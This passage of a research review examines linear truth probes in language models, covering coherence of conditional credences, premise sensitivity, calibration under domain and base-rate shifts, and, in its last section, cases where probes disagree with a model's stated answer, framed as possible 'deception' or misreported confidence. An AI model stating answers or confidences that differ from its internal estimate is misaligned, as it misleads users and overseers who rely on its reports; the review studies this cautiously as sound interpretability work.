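If a probe reads truth, it should also work when a claim comes as a question and an answer. Using Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers took probes trained on simple statements and tested them on question–answer pairs from MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) and TriviaQA (trivia questions). Putting example questions and answers in the prompt generally helped the probes rank right answers above wrong ones, but often did not improve their calibration. On MMLU, it made almost no difference whether all five examples were correct or only two. The probes trained on simple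 statements also generally ranked MMLU answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself.

The researchers also used the probe to filter the model's answers to trivia questions. They generated 20 answers to each question and kept those with a probe credence above 0.5, which raised the share of correct answers from 55.3% to 64.1%. The filter kept 80.3% of all answers, which implies that it kept about 65% of the wrong ones.

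The same probes also worked on tasks where the right answer depended on a passage in the prompt. A probe trained on facts about the world can therefore respond to the surrounding text. This raises the question of whether its credence in one statement changes sensibly when another statement comes before it.

### Probing "Given x, P"

Dies and colleagues study conditionals, and they check the credences themselves rather than the ranking. They want to measure how firmly a model holds a belief. They start from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's idea that a stable belief stays probable given anything else the believer doesn't reject.

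They test 12 models released between February 2024 and March 2025, ranging from Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen2.5-72B. For each model, they run a three-class probe on test statements about the locations of cities, medical uses of drugs and definitions of words. A statement counts as believed if "true" gets the highest of the three probabilities, and as disbelieved if "false" does. They then combine every believed statement P with every other statement x that isn't disbelieved to form "Given x, P", which makes about 30 million sentences across all models and subjects.

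A separate three-class probe reads these sentences. To train it, Dies and colleagues need to label conditionals as true, false or neither, and they use a truth table due to the logicians William Cooper and John Cantwell:

| | P true | P false | P neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| x true | true | false | neither |
| x neither | true | false | neither |
| x false | neither | neither | neither |

On this account, a conditional with a false antecedent is like a bet that has been called off.

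The probability that such a conditional is true differs from the usual conditional probability. Suppose x has a probability of 0.5, P has a probability of 0.4, P is true only if x is, and each statement is either true or false. The usual probability of P given x is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The conditional is true with probability 0.4, false with probability 0.1 and neither with probability 0.5. Dividing 0.4 by 0.4 + 0.1 recovers the 0.8. Dies and colleagues leave out this division in their main analysis because they want a shift from "true" to "neither" to count against the belief in P.

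### Four inequalities

Let T, F and N be the probabilities of "true", "false" and "neither", with a subscript for P, x or the conditional c. The truth table implies four rules. The last column gives the range of rates at which the probes broke each rule across the 36 combinations of model and subject.

| Rule | Reason | Pairs that break it |
|---|---|---|
| T_c ≤ T_P | The conditional is true only if P is true | 2.1% to 13.4% |
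| F_c ≤ F_P | The conditional is false only if P is false | 45.4% to 93.9% |
| N_c ≥ F_x | The conditional is neither whenever x is false | 3.4% to 31.7% |
| N_c ≤ N_P + F_x | The conditional is neither only if P is neither or x is false | 67.9% to 96.6% |

Dies and colleagues prove that these four rules are also sufficient. If the nine probabilities satisfy them, some joint distribution over the truth values of x and P produces those probabilities. The proof applies to one pair at a time, so a model's credences could satisfy the rules for every pair even if no single distribution fitted them all.

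These rules generalise the bounds for "and". If x and P can't be "neither", the last two rules force N_c to equal F_x, and the conditional is true exactly when x and P are both true. T_c is then the probability of "x and P", and the four rules together require it to be at least 0, at least T_x + T_P − 1, and at most the smaller of T_x and T_P. The test is therefore related to a test of conjunction, although the probed sentence uses the word "given".

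The last two rules also help explain why almost no pairs were exactly coherent. They require N_c to lie between F_x and F_x + N_P. For a confidently believed city location, N_P may be 0.01, so the conditional probe's output has to fall within an interval 0.01 wide. In every model, at least 99.8% of city pairs fell outside this interval, usually above it.

In most violations, adding "Given x" increased the probabilities of "false" and "neither" by more than coherence allows. Dies and colleagues suggest that this is partly because those probabilities are very small for P and x alone, and partly because the model reads x before P, which can alter the activation for P.

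The training data may contribute too. Dies and colleagues trained and calibrated the conditional probe on equal numbers of all nine combinations in the truth table. Five of these give "neither", so 56% of the probe's examples had that label, compared with 24% of the single statements about cities, 41% of those about words and 14% of those about drugs. When the activations give a calibrated probe little information about a sentence, its probabilities are close to the label frequencies in its calibration data. The conditional probe would therefore tend to give "neither" more probability than the single-statement probe does, even if the model represented both sentences well.

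### How close is close?

The median root-mean-square distances from coherence, from 0.015 to 0.062 depending on the subject, look small beside these violation rates. One reason is that the distance averages over nine numbers. Here is an invented pair:

| | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| x | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Given x, P | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The probability of "false" for the conditional is 0.04 too high. The probability of "neither" is 0.11 too high, since it can be at most 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09. But the nearest coherent set of probabilities spreads the correction over all three rows, so the distance is only 0.035.

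Another reason is that, in the chosen pairs, P is always believed and x is never disbelieved, so a probe that ignored "Given x" would do well. If P and x both have probabilities of 0.97, 0.01 and 0.02, repeating P's numbers for the conditional satisfies all four rules. The small distances therefore don't show that the activation relates x to P. Replacing each pair's conditional reading with one from another pair, then comparing the distances before and after, would show how much of the closeness comes from confident readings alone.

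The training labels could also produce coherence by themselves. Dies and colleagues label x and P from databases and compute the conditional's label from the truth table, so the three labels are always consistent. A probe that reproduced every label with full confidence would be exactly coherent whatever the model believed, so coherence here partly measures how accurately the probes classify.

Calibration works against coherence to some extent, because Dies and colleagues fit one function to the single-statement probe's scores and another to the conditional probe's, without requiring the two functions to agree. The type of probe also matters. A support vector machine was about as far from coherence as the main probe, but a mean-difference probe was generally farther, especially for cities and words. Since the models and sentences were the same, that extra incoherence must come from the measurement.

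### Reading "x and P"

As a check, Dies and colleagues also derive the conditional's three probabilities from a probe trained on sentences of the form "x and P". This probe returns nine probabilities, one for each combination of truth values. The results are again fairly close to coherent. The nine probabilities always sum to 1, but they can still be incoherent with the credences in x and P, because those come from the single-statement probe.

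This is an indirect test of the bounds for "and", since the same four inequalities apply. A direct test would report how often, and by how much, the probability that both statements are true falls outside the bounds set by the separate credences in x and P. Dies and colleagues report the overall distance instead, and they don't test "or". *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) reports moderate coherence for probe credences.

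The estimated conditional probabilities changed when "x and P" was reversed to "P and x", although the two are equivalent. The size of the change varied a good deal between models and subjects. Dies and colleagues trained a new probe for the reversed sentences, so some of the difference could come from the probe's training. They don't take it as evidence that the model's beliefs depend on word order, since nothing in a language model's training requires the two sentences to have similar activations. But the difference does count against reading either probe's output as the model's credence in the conjunction, because the two outputs can't both be right.

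### Unstable beliefs under pressure

The stability of P is the share of statements x for which the probability of "true" for "Given x, P" stays above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" that any believed statement received, which ranged from 0.36 to 0.56 across models and subjects. The median model had an average stability of 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for words.

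Nearly all the pairs join statements about different cities, drugs or words. Being told that Surat is in India shouldn't affect anyone's credence that Oslo is in Norway. Much of the instability is therefore probably sensitivity to irrelevant text rather than reasonable updating on evidence.

The credence in P alone explained a little under half of the variation in stability. The rest was not just noise, since it was positively correlated between models in 99% of comparisons, with median correlations of 0.23 to 0.31 in the three subjects. The same statements tended to be unusually fragile in different models. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that this could come from the statements or the shared method rather than from how each model's beliefs fit together.

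They also tested whether stability predicts behaviour. They asked each model whether a statement was true or false, then expressed doubt three times, asking for another answer each time. They measured the average absolute change per challenge in the model's output probability for its initial answer. If the probability went from 0.95 to 0.90, then 0.80, then 0.85, the average would be about 0.067. To separate stability from strength of belief, they compared pairs of statements with almost the same probe credence but different stability.

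The less stable statement moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The median differences were 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for drugs and 0.022 for words. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in 24. Calculating stability from "x and P" sentences instead reduced the number of combinations in which the less stable statement moved more to 26. The effects were closer to zero in the base versions of the models, which may be because those models haven't learned to follow instructions in a conversation.

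This is modest evidence that the readings reflect something about the model and not only the labels, because the labels don't show which true statements a model will waver on. But the 36 results aren't independent, since they share models and statements. The association also needn't mean that the model relies on the links between its beliefs, since an obscure fact might be easy to disturb with irrelevant text and also easy to talk a model out of.

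### Premises and hypotheses

*Truth-value judgment in language models* measures the effect of irrelevant text directly, by comparing a probe's credence in a hypothesis on its own with its credence after a premise. For example, the premise might describe a picture of four children playing in water, and the hypothesis might be that the children are wet. The paper uses picture descriptions from the SNLI dataset and school science questions from EntailmentBank. Each prompt calls the premise "correct" or "incorrect", and the probe reads its credence in the hypothesis from the activations at the word "correct" or "incorrect" that follows the hypothesis.

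The premise effect is how much the credence in the hypothesis changes when a "correct" premise comes before it. The researchers use it to define five error scores. The last four are expressed as multiples of the premise effect, so that probes that react strongly can be compared with probes that react weakly.

| Score | Error |
|---|---|
| SV | A supporting premise lowers the credence, or a contradicting one raises it |
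| E1 | A premise made of random letters changes the credence |
| E2 | An unrelated premise changes the credence |
| E3 | Calling the premise incorrect moves the credence the same way as calling it correct |
| E4 | Calling the premise correct or incorrect makes a difference |

E3 follows from the probability rules if the model takes the text at its word. For a hypothesis H and a premise Q,

$$p(H) = p(Q)\,p(H \mid Q) + p(\text{not-}Q)\,p(H \mid \text{not-}Q)$$

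The credence in H is a weighted average of the credences in H given Q and given not-Q, so Q and not-Q can't both raise it. E4 applies to a model that ignores the label and relies on its own view of the premise. The E3 and E4 scores always add up to at least 1, so no probe can score 0 on both. For example, if labelling the premise "correct" raises the credence by 0.2, a score of 0 on E3 requires that "incorrect" not raise it, while a score of 0 on E4 requires that "incorrect" also raise it by 0.2.

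The table gives results for logistic probes on Llama-2-7B at the layer where each was most accurate. The credences are averages over hypotheses that the premise supports.

| Dataset and training | H alone | After "correct" premise | After "incorrect" premise | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, trained without premises | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| EntailmentBank, trained with premises | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
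| SNLI, trained without premises | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| SNLI, trained with premises | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The probes reacted to premises in the right direction on average, even when their training data contained none. But an E1 of about 1 means a string of random letters typically changed the credence as much as a relevant premise did. Training with premises roughly halved this error on both datasets, which suggests part of it comes from the probe. In every row, a supporting premise raised the credence even when the prompt called the premise incorrect. For SNLI without premises in training, a supporting premise raised the credence more when the prompt called it incorrect than when it called it correct. SNLI is a flawed test of this because the wording of a hypothesis often reveals its label, and the researchers think this affected the logistic probe.

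Llama-2-13B didn't reliably do better than the 7B model. For logistic probes trained on EntailmentBank without premises, both of its errors were higher (E1 was 1.80 and E2 was 1.45), but on SNLI both were lower. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, instruction tuning made credences depend more on whether the prompt presented the premise as correct. Tuned models may therefore be more likely to treat earlier assertions as true.

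These scores don't measure negation gaps in the hypothesis, because the researchers combine the readings for "correct" and "incorrect" into one credence, as contrast-consistent search does.

### Changing the premise from inside

A probe's credence in the hypothesis could depend on the premise even if the model doesn't use the probed direction. To test this, the researchers ran Llama-2-13B on EntailmentBank prompts and shifted its activations in layers 8 to 14 towards "false" along a probe's direction. They did this at the word "correct" that ends the premise and at the full stop after it. The shift equalled the distance between the average true and average false activations. They then read the credence in the hypothesis along the same direction.

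Shifting the premise towards "false" lowered credences in hypotheses that the premise supported and raised them in those it contradicted. This difference is the most convincing part of the result, because both kinds of hypothesis would have moved towards "false" if attention had merely copied the shift from the premise. The model seems to have combined the altered premise with its representation of how the two sentences were related.

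The largest change was a fall of about ten percentage points for supported hypotheses, and shifting along the logistic probe's direction had less effect than shifting along the mean-difference direction. Replacing "correct" with "incorrect" in the premise caused a larger fall, lowering the average credence in supported hypotheses from 0.86 to 0.58, as measured by a mean-difference probe trained with premises. The researchers conclude that the direction is one of the causes of how the model judges the hypothesis. They measured the outcome with a probe, so the experiment shows that one internal reading depends on another but doesn't show that the model's answers would change.

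## Do probe credences stay calibrated across domains?

A probe's credences can obey the probability rules and still be much too high. They are calibrated if they match how often the statements are true, so about 80% of the statements given a credence of 0.8 should be true. We can test this by grouping labelled statements by credence and counting how many in each group are true. The table shows this for 100 invented statements.

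| Average credence | Statements | Share true | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

This probe is overconfident at the top, where it gives 0.9 to 40 statements and only 30 of them are true.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the size of each group:

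$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|t_b - p_b\bigr|$$

Here group *b* contains n_b of the N statements, t_b is the share of them that are true, and p_b is their average credence. The probe in the table has an ECE of 0.10.

The Brier score is the average squared error of the individual credences, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

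If every statement has its group's average credence, the Brier score here is 0.21. Miscalibration accounts for only 0.0125 of that, and the rest comes from groups that mix true and false statements. A probe that gave all 100 statements a credence of 0.54, the overall share of truths, would have an ECE of 0 but a Brier score of 0.248, because failing to separate true statements from false ones raises the Brier score without affecting ECE.

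Small test sets inflate ECE. With 100 statements spread evenly over ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.10 on average, because the share of true statements in a group of ten rarely matches the group's average credence exactly.

### Recalibration

If a probe is miscalibrated, a researcher can fit a curve that maps its scores to better credences. Temperature scaling divides every score by one number, T. Platt scaling multiplies the scores by a and adds b:

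$$p = \sigma(s/T) \qquad\qquad p = \sigma(a s + b)$$

With T = 2, scores of 2 and −2 give credences of 0.73 and 0.27 instead of 0.88 and 0.12, while a credence of 0.5 is unchanged. Platt scaling can change a credence of 0.5. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, a score of 2 gives a credence of 0.5 instead of 0.88. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function, which is more flexible but needs more labels. None of these methods can reverse the order of two statements if a is positive, but they can make the credences less coherent.

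A calibration curve fitted on one kind of statement may be wrong for other kinds. Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that when a language model grades other models' answers, whether 80% of the cases it scores 0.8 are correct depends on the collection of cases as well as on the grader. The same is true of probes. A probe can also be calibrated on a whole collection but miscalibrated on parts of it. Suppose it gives 0.8 to equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, and 95% of the affirmative ones and 65% of the negated ones are true. Its score is right for the collection as a whole, but too low for the affirmative sentences and too high for the negated ones.

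### When the share of true statements changes

Datasets for truth probes usually contain about as many true statements as false ones, because researchers build them that way. Suppose someone trains a probe on such a dataset and then applies it to a collection of rumours, of which one in ten is true. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a statement with activation h is true:

$$\frac{p(\text{true}\mid h)}{p(\text{false}\mid h)} = \frac{p(h\mid\text{true})}{p(h\mid\text{false})}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

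Here π is the share of true statements in the collection. The first fraction on the right is how much more often true statements produce this activation than false ones do. If that fraction stays the same while the share of truths changes from π to π′, taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

A credence of 0.8 has log-odds of 1.39. Changing the share from one half (log-odds of 0) to one in ten (log-odds of −2.20) lowers the credence's log-odds to −0.81, which is a credence of about 0.31. By the same formula, 0.5 becomes 0.1, 0.95 becomes 0.68 and 0.99 becomes 0.92.

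A probe's calibration can change with the share of true statements even when its AUC does not. Suppose a probe gives 0.8 to 80% of true statements and 20% of false ones, and 0.2 to the rest. In a collection of 500 true and 500 false statements, 400 true and 100 false ones get 0.8, so 80% of the statements given 0.8 are true. In a collection of 100 true and 900 false statements, 80 true and 180 false ones get 0.8, so only 31% of the statements given 0.8 are true. The AUC is 0.80 in both collections, but the ECE rises from 0 in the first to 0.26 in the second.

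The correction changes only the constant in the probe's score. It requires knowing what share of the rumours are true, but not labelling each one. One way to estimate the share is to guess it, correct the credences, take their average as the next guess, and repeat until the guess stops changing. Afrin and Shihab include this method in their comparison.

The constant added to correct a sentence's credence must be subtracted for the sentence's negation. If one rumour in ten is true, nine in ten of the rumours' negations are true. A probe that gives a rumour 0.8 and its negation 0.2 should therefore be corrected to 0.31 and 0.69. Using the same sign for both would give 0.31 and 0.03, which don't sum to 1.

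### When the activations change

All this assumes that true rumours produce the same activations as true statements in the training data. A change of subject or style can make that assumption false in two different ways.

The mild case is a shift that affects true and false statements equally. If moving to a new subject adds the same vector d to every activation, every score changes by w·d. The ranking of the statements stays the same, but the credences are all too high or all too low. This is probably what happened when Bürger and colleagues' classifier called false statements about cities true, even though its truth direction ranked them below every true one. Changing the constant added to the score fixes the problem, but finding the right constant requires labels. Without them, a rise in the average score could mean that more of the statements are true or that the change of subject has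 shifted the activations, and the repeated-guess method would treat the whole rise as an increase in true statements.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no procedure with labels in one domain and only unlabelled cases in another can guarantee calibration in the second. For example, suppose a probe gives 0.8 to every statement on a new subject. Without labels, a researcher can't tell whether 80% or 30% of those statements are true, and any credence substituted for 0.8 will be off by at least 0.25 in at least one of the two cases.

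The problem is more severe when the truth direction itself changes. A probe trained on affirmative sentences can rank negated ones in reverse, and fixing that requires finding a new direction, not just recalibrating. Platt scaling with labels from the new domain might still bring the ECE close to 0, but only by shrinking the slope a until every statement gets a credence near the overall share of true statements.

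AUC and ECE are therefore worth measuring together in a new domain. If AUC stays about the same and ECE rises, the probe's direction still separates true statements from false ones, but its credences match the frequency of true statements less closely.

### Medical statements in four styles

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) comes close to isolating this effect. The researchers took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, and paired each once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's shorthand and internet slang. The researchers then asked four instruction-tuned models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B) whether each answer was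 medically correct, and read the activation at the end of that question, before the model replied. They trained logistic probes on 400 of the MedQA questions in textbook style and tested them on the other 100 in all four styles.

| Style | AUC | ECE, all 200 test statements | ECE, half of them | The same half after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Patient | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
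| Clinical note | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Colloquial | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

The figures are averages over the four models. Exactly half the statements were true in every style, so the base-rate correction would have changed nothing. Outside the training style, the ranking got somewhat worse, most of all for clinical notes, and the credences themselves shifted a lot. For Llama-3-8B, the cut-off that best separated right from wrong answers was 0.64 in textbook style, 0.97 in patient style, 1.00 in clinical notes and 0.04 in slang, so a credence of 0.5 would be fairly high for a statement in slang but low for the same claim in a patient's words.

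The probes were badly calibrated even in textbook style, probably because of overfitting. Each probe was trained on 800 statements, while the activations have 2,304 to 4,096 dimensions. With more dimensions than statements, a linear probe can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, whatever their labels, and fitting then favours large weights and extreme scores. On one statistics question, the probe for Llama-3-8B gave the wrong answer a credence of 1.000 and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249, which are less extreme but still higher for the wrong answer.

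For the last two columns, Mishra and colleagues fitted Platt curves on half the test statements and measured ECE on the other half, for each model and style. Only one of the 16 combinations had an ECE below 0.05, a common threshold for good calibration. They conclude that recalibration is necessary but not sufficient. That may be a little too strong, since the remaining error of 0.09 in textbook style is about what a perfectly calibrated probe would show on 100 statements. The errors of 0.14 to 0.17 in the other styles are harder to explain by chance.

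The researchers also trained probes on some medical specialties and tested them on others, and the AUC fell by only 0.03. When they applied the MedQA probes to other exam collections, it fell by 0.12 on medical questions from MMLU and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions. They don't report calibration error for these collections, but the average AUC on MedMCQA was about 0.56, so even calibrated credences would have to stay near 0.5.

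A probe trained on rewritten MedMCQA statements reached an AUC of 0.77 on others of the same kind, so the models seem to know something about the material. Truth may lie along a different direction there. Rewriting MedMCQA questions in MedQA's format made no difference, and Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how the exam writers construct wrong answers. Answer length could also be part of the explanation. Claude tended to write correct answers longer than wrong ones, and word count alone gave an AUC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten statements, but only 0.52 on the original MedMCQA answers. A probe that relied partly on length would lose that advantage on the original answers. A probe trained and tested on MedQA's original answers reached an AUC of only 0.65, about the same as the transferred probe's on MMLU. The researchers argue that length doesn't affect their comparisons, which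 is reasonable for the four styles but less so for the other collections.

The results on style are mixed for the uniformity condition. Much of the direction carries over between styles, but the constant has to be set again for each one, using labels that uniformity was supposed to make unnecessary.

Recalibrating for a new task may take only a few labels. Afrin and Shihab tested 13 language models as graders on eight kinds of task, and recalibrated the probabilities the models stated. Platt scaling fitted on another task did harm in 34% of transfers by their measure, while temperature scaling with just 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9%. Temperature scaling leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged, though, so it wouldn't correct the shifting cut-offs in the medical experiment.

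### Abstaining instead of recalibrating

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that the probabilities from their three-class probe aren't calibrated. They add conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels and controls how often the set leaves out the right one.

The method computes a misfit score for each possible label y of a statement:

$$\text{misfit}(y) = \frac{1 - \bigl(p_y - \max_{k\neq y} p_k\bigr)}{2}$$

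If the probe returns 0.7 for "true", 0.1 for "false" and 0.2 for "neither", the misfits are 0.25, 0.80 and 0.75. The researcher then uses a held-back set of labelled statements to set a threshold, chosen so that 90% of the statements have a misfit within it for their correct label. For a new statement, the probe keeps every label whose misfit is within the threshold. It predicts a label if exactly one remains and abstains otherwise. With a threshold of 0.6, the probe predicts "true" in the example above. If it had returned 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40 instead, both "true" (misfit 0.475) and "neither" (0.525) would remain, so it would abstain.

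For new statements drawn from the same population, the set contains the right label about 90% of the time. This helps avoid unjustified verdicts, but it isn't calibration, because it doesn't show whether 70% of the statements given 0.7 are true. The guarantee fails in a new domain for the same reason that a Platt curve does.

### Probes that predict a right answer

Other studies of calibration across domains use correctness probes, which estimate whether the model's own answer is right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari et al., 2026) studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast news events. The model receives a question, such as where a court hearing will take place, usually with several news articles. It then reasons, answers and states a probability that its answer is correct.

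Their main probe reads layer 21 across the text up to the end of the reasoning. It measures which features of the activations tend to rise and fall together, and passes those measurements to a linear classifier. The researchers did not recalibrate the probe, but they kept the version with the lowest log loss on held-out questions. They tested it on 302 questions with ten attempts each.

| Questions | ECE of the probe | ECE of stated probabilities |
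|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 |

The model's stated probabilities were too high in the upper range. Answers with a stated probability of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those with about 0.75 were right 44% of the time. The probe was better calibrated than the stated probabilities on all three sources, though its error on Al Jazeera questions was about three times its error on familiar ones.

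Some of that increase may be a base-rate effect. All the Sky Sports questions and some of the Al Jazeera ones came without articles. The forecaster was right 86–94% of the time when an article contained the answer and only 26–33% of the time when none did. Removing the articles therefore probably lowers the share of right answers, which alone could make a good probe overconfident.

Calibration also depended on the type of probe. Probes that learn which tokens to weight most heavily ranked answers well but were persistently overconfident. On two other models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, the chosen probes had expected calibration errors of 0.054 and 0.102, compared with 0.287 and 0.255 for the models' stated probabilities.

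The comparison favors the probe in one respect, because the probe was trained on thousands of labels and the stated probabilities were not adjusted. On the forecaster's usual questions, both had an AUC of about 0.76, so recalibrating the stated probabilities might have closed most of the gap. In a separate experiment on mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues did recalibrate the alternatives. They trained probes on problems from the MATH dataset and tested them on harder competition problems. For ordinary Qwen3-8B, the probe was much better calibrated than the best recalibrated alternative (0.083 against 0.270). For a version of the model they had trained to state well-calibrated confidence, recalibrated stated probabilities did slightly better (0.125 against 0.143), although the probe ranked answers better.

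Transfer from MATH to competition problems stays within mathematics. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that probes for a model's chance of answering correctly transfer reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain, especially mathematics, but not consistently across domains, such as from factual questions to mathematics. Teplica and colleagues cite earlier studies with the same pattern, in which such probes are among the best methods on familiar data but perform poorly elsewhere.

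Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, trained logistic probes on models that answer questions about video clips. The probes predict whether the frames so far contain the evidence needed to answer a question, so their output isn't a credence in the truth of any sentence. In seven models, they distinguished sufficient from insufficient evidence with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.91, and probes could still rank clips from benchmark families absent from their training.

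The video experiments also show that results can depend heavily on the choice of examples. When all the clips without evidence came from before the evidence appeared, elapsed time alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.95. Drawing them from both before and after the evidence reduced this to 0.53. A probe could look well calibrated on the first selection by tracking time and then fail on the second. Ben-Ami and colleagues' rule for when a model should answer uses the rank of the probe's output among the training scores, rather than treating the output as a probability.

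### Calibrated to the world or faithful to the model?

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 in each of 100 statements about minor historical battles, and 70 of them are true. A probe that read the model's credences perfectly would return 0.95 for each statement and have an ECE of 0.25. A probe trained on the truth labels would learn to return 0.7, which is perfectly calibrated but 0.25 below the model's credence.

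Let c be the model's credence and r(c) the share of true statements among those with that credence. If the activations carry no information about truth beyond c, the best probe trained on truth labels returns r(c), which equals c only if the model is calibrated. If r is strictly increasing, a probe that returns c and one that returns r(c) have the same AUC, so a high AUC doesn't show which of the two a probe returns. If the activations do carry further information, such as how obscure the battle in a statement is, the probe trained on truth labels can be more accurate than the model's credences.

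A graded training target doesn't solve this. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trains some of its probes on the share of 50 sampled answers that are correct, but an overconfident model's credences would be higher than that share.

Recalibration has the same ambiguity. If the probe is overconfident because of overfitting, recalibration corrects a measurement error. If the model is overconfident and the probe reads it correctly, recalibration replaces the model's credence with a better estimate of the truth. The ECE is the same in both cases. In the medical experiment, the error is more likely to be in the probe, because 800 examples are few for so many numbers and because the best cut-off moved from 0.97 to 0.04 when only the style changed. That shift is probably too large to come only from the model becoming more sceptical of claims written in slang.

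Sarfati and colleagues describe the forecaster's overconfidence as "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". On this reading, the model has a well-calibrated internal estimate and states a higher number. But the model's internal confidence might match the number it states, while the probe has learned from the labels how often such confidence is justified. The calibration results fit both explanations.

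Their other evidence bears more directly on the model. In 1,792 cases, they removed a news article from the forecaster's prompt or inserted a misleading one, then measured how the stated probability and the output of a layer-20 probe changed. The sizes of the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.565, and their directions matched in 83.6% of cases. In 107 cases, removing an article changed the stated probability by more than 0.05 but changed the written reasoning no more than would be expected by chance. The probe's output still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of these. A probe that had learned only general facts about which questions are hard would be unlikely to follow the model this closely from one prompt to another. But the probe's level could still be wrong, because a probe that always returned r(c) would also rise and fall with c.

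To get the level right, a probe would need labels that reflect which statements the model accepts. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad partly achieve this with their three-class probe. For the "true" class, they first fit a rough version, score every token in the true statements, and keep only high-scoring tokens as examples. A true statement that the model rejects should therefore contribute few examples or none. But they don't filter the false statements this way, so a false statement that the model accepts still trains the probe to classify it as untrue.

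Common misconceptions would make a good test of whether a probe is faithful to the model. If the model firmly accepts a falsehood, a faithful probe should assign that falsehood a high credence, even though this makes the probe's calibration worse. To choose the test statements, a researcher would first have to find out which falsehoods the model accepts, and the obvious way is to ask it.

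## When the probe and the model's answer disagree, which shows what the model believes?

Asking a model which falsehoods it accepts works only if its answers express its beliefs. A probe often disagrees with the model's direct answer, and on average the probe is right slightly more often. But researchers usually train probes on truth labels, so a probe could be right more often than the model even if the model believed every answer it gave. The probe's higher accuracy is therefore not enough to support some researchers' conclusion that models know the truth and say something else.

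### Three kinds of mismatch

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes' answers with the direct answers of two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They used yes–no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science questions with one right and one wrong option (SciQ), and claims to judge true or false (CREAK). To get the direct answer, they compared the model's output probabilities for the two options. The probe was a logistic classifier trained on last-layer activations to tell right answers from wrong ones.

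| Dataset | Model | Direct answer (% right) | Probe (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 |

To see where the probe's advantage came from, they sorted the questions by how much probability each method gave to the right answer, with cut-offs at one third and two thirds:

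| | Model below 1/3 | Model in between | Model above 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe above 2/3 | "Deception" | Heterogeneity | Agreement |
| Probe in between | Model confabulation | Agreement | Heterogeneity |
| Probe below 1/3 | Agreement | Probe confabulation | Probe error |

In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues put the word in quotation marks because this mismatch is necessary but not sufficient for believing one thing and saying another. In model confabulation, the model is confidently wrong while the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, either the probe or the model is confidently right while the other is unsure, so each does better on different questions.

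Confident contradictions between the probe and the model's answer were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, where the answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and it also had many probe errors. Most other mismatches occurred where the probe, the answer or both had low confidence.

When a model confabulates, a probe can be more accurate than the model's answers without detecting any hidden knowledge. Suppose that on 100 hard questions the model gives its answers a probability of 0.9 and gets 45 right, while the probe gives its answers 0.55 and gets 55 right. The probe gets ten more right, but its confidence in each answer is low. Liu and colleagues think that better calibration on uncertain questions explains much of the probes' advantage. GPT-J's probes were well calibrated, while its output probabilities were reasonably calibrated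 only on SciQ.

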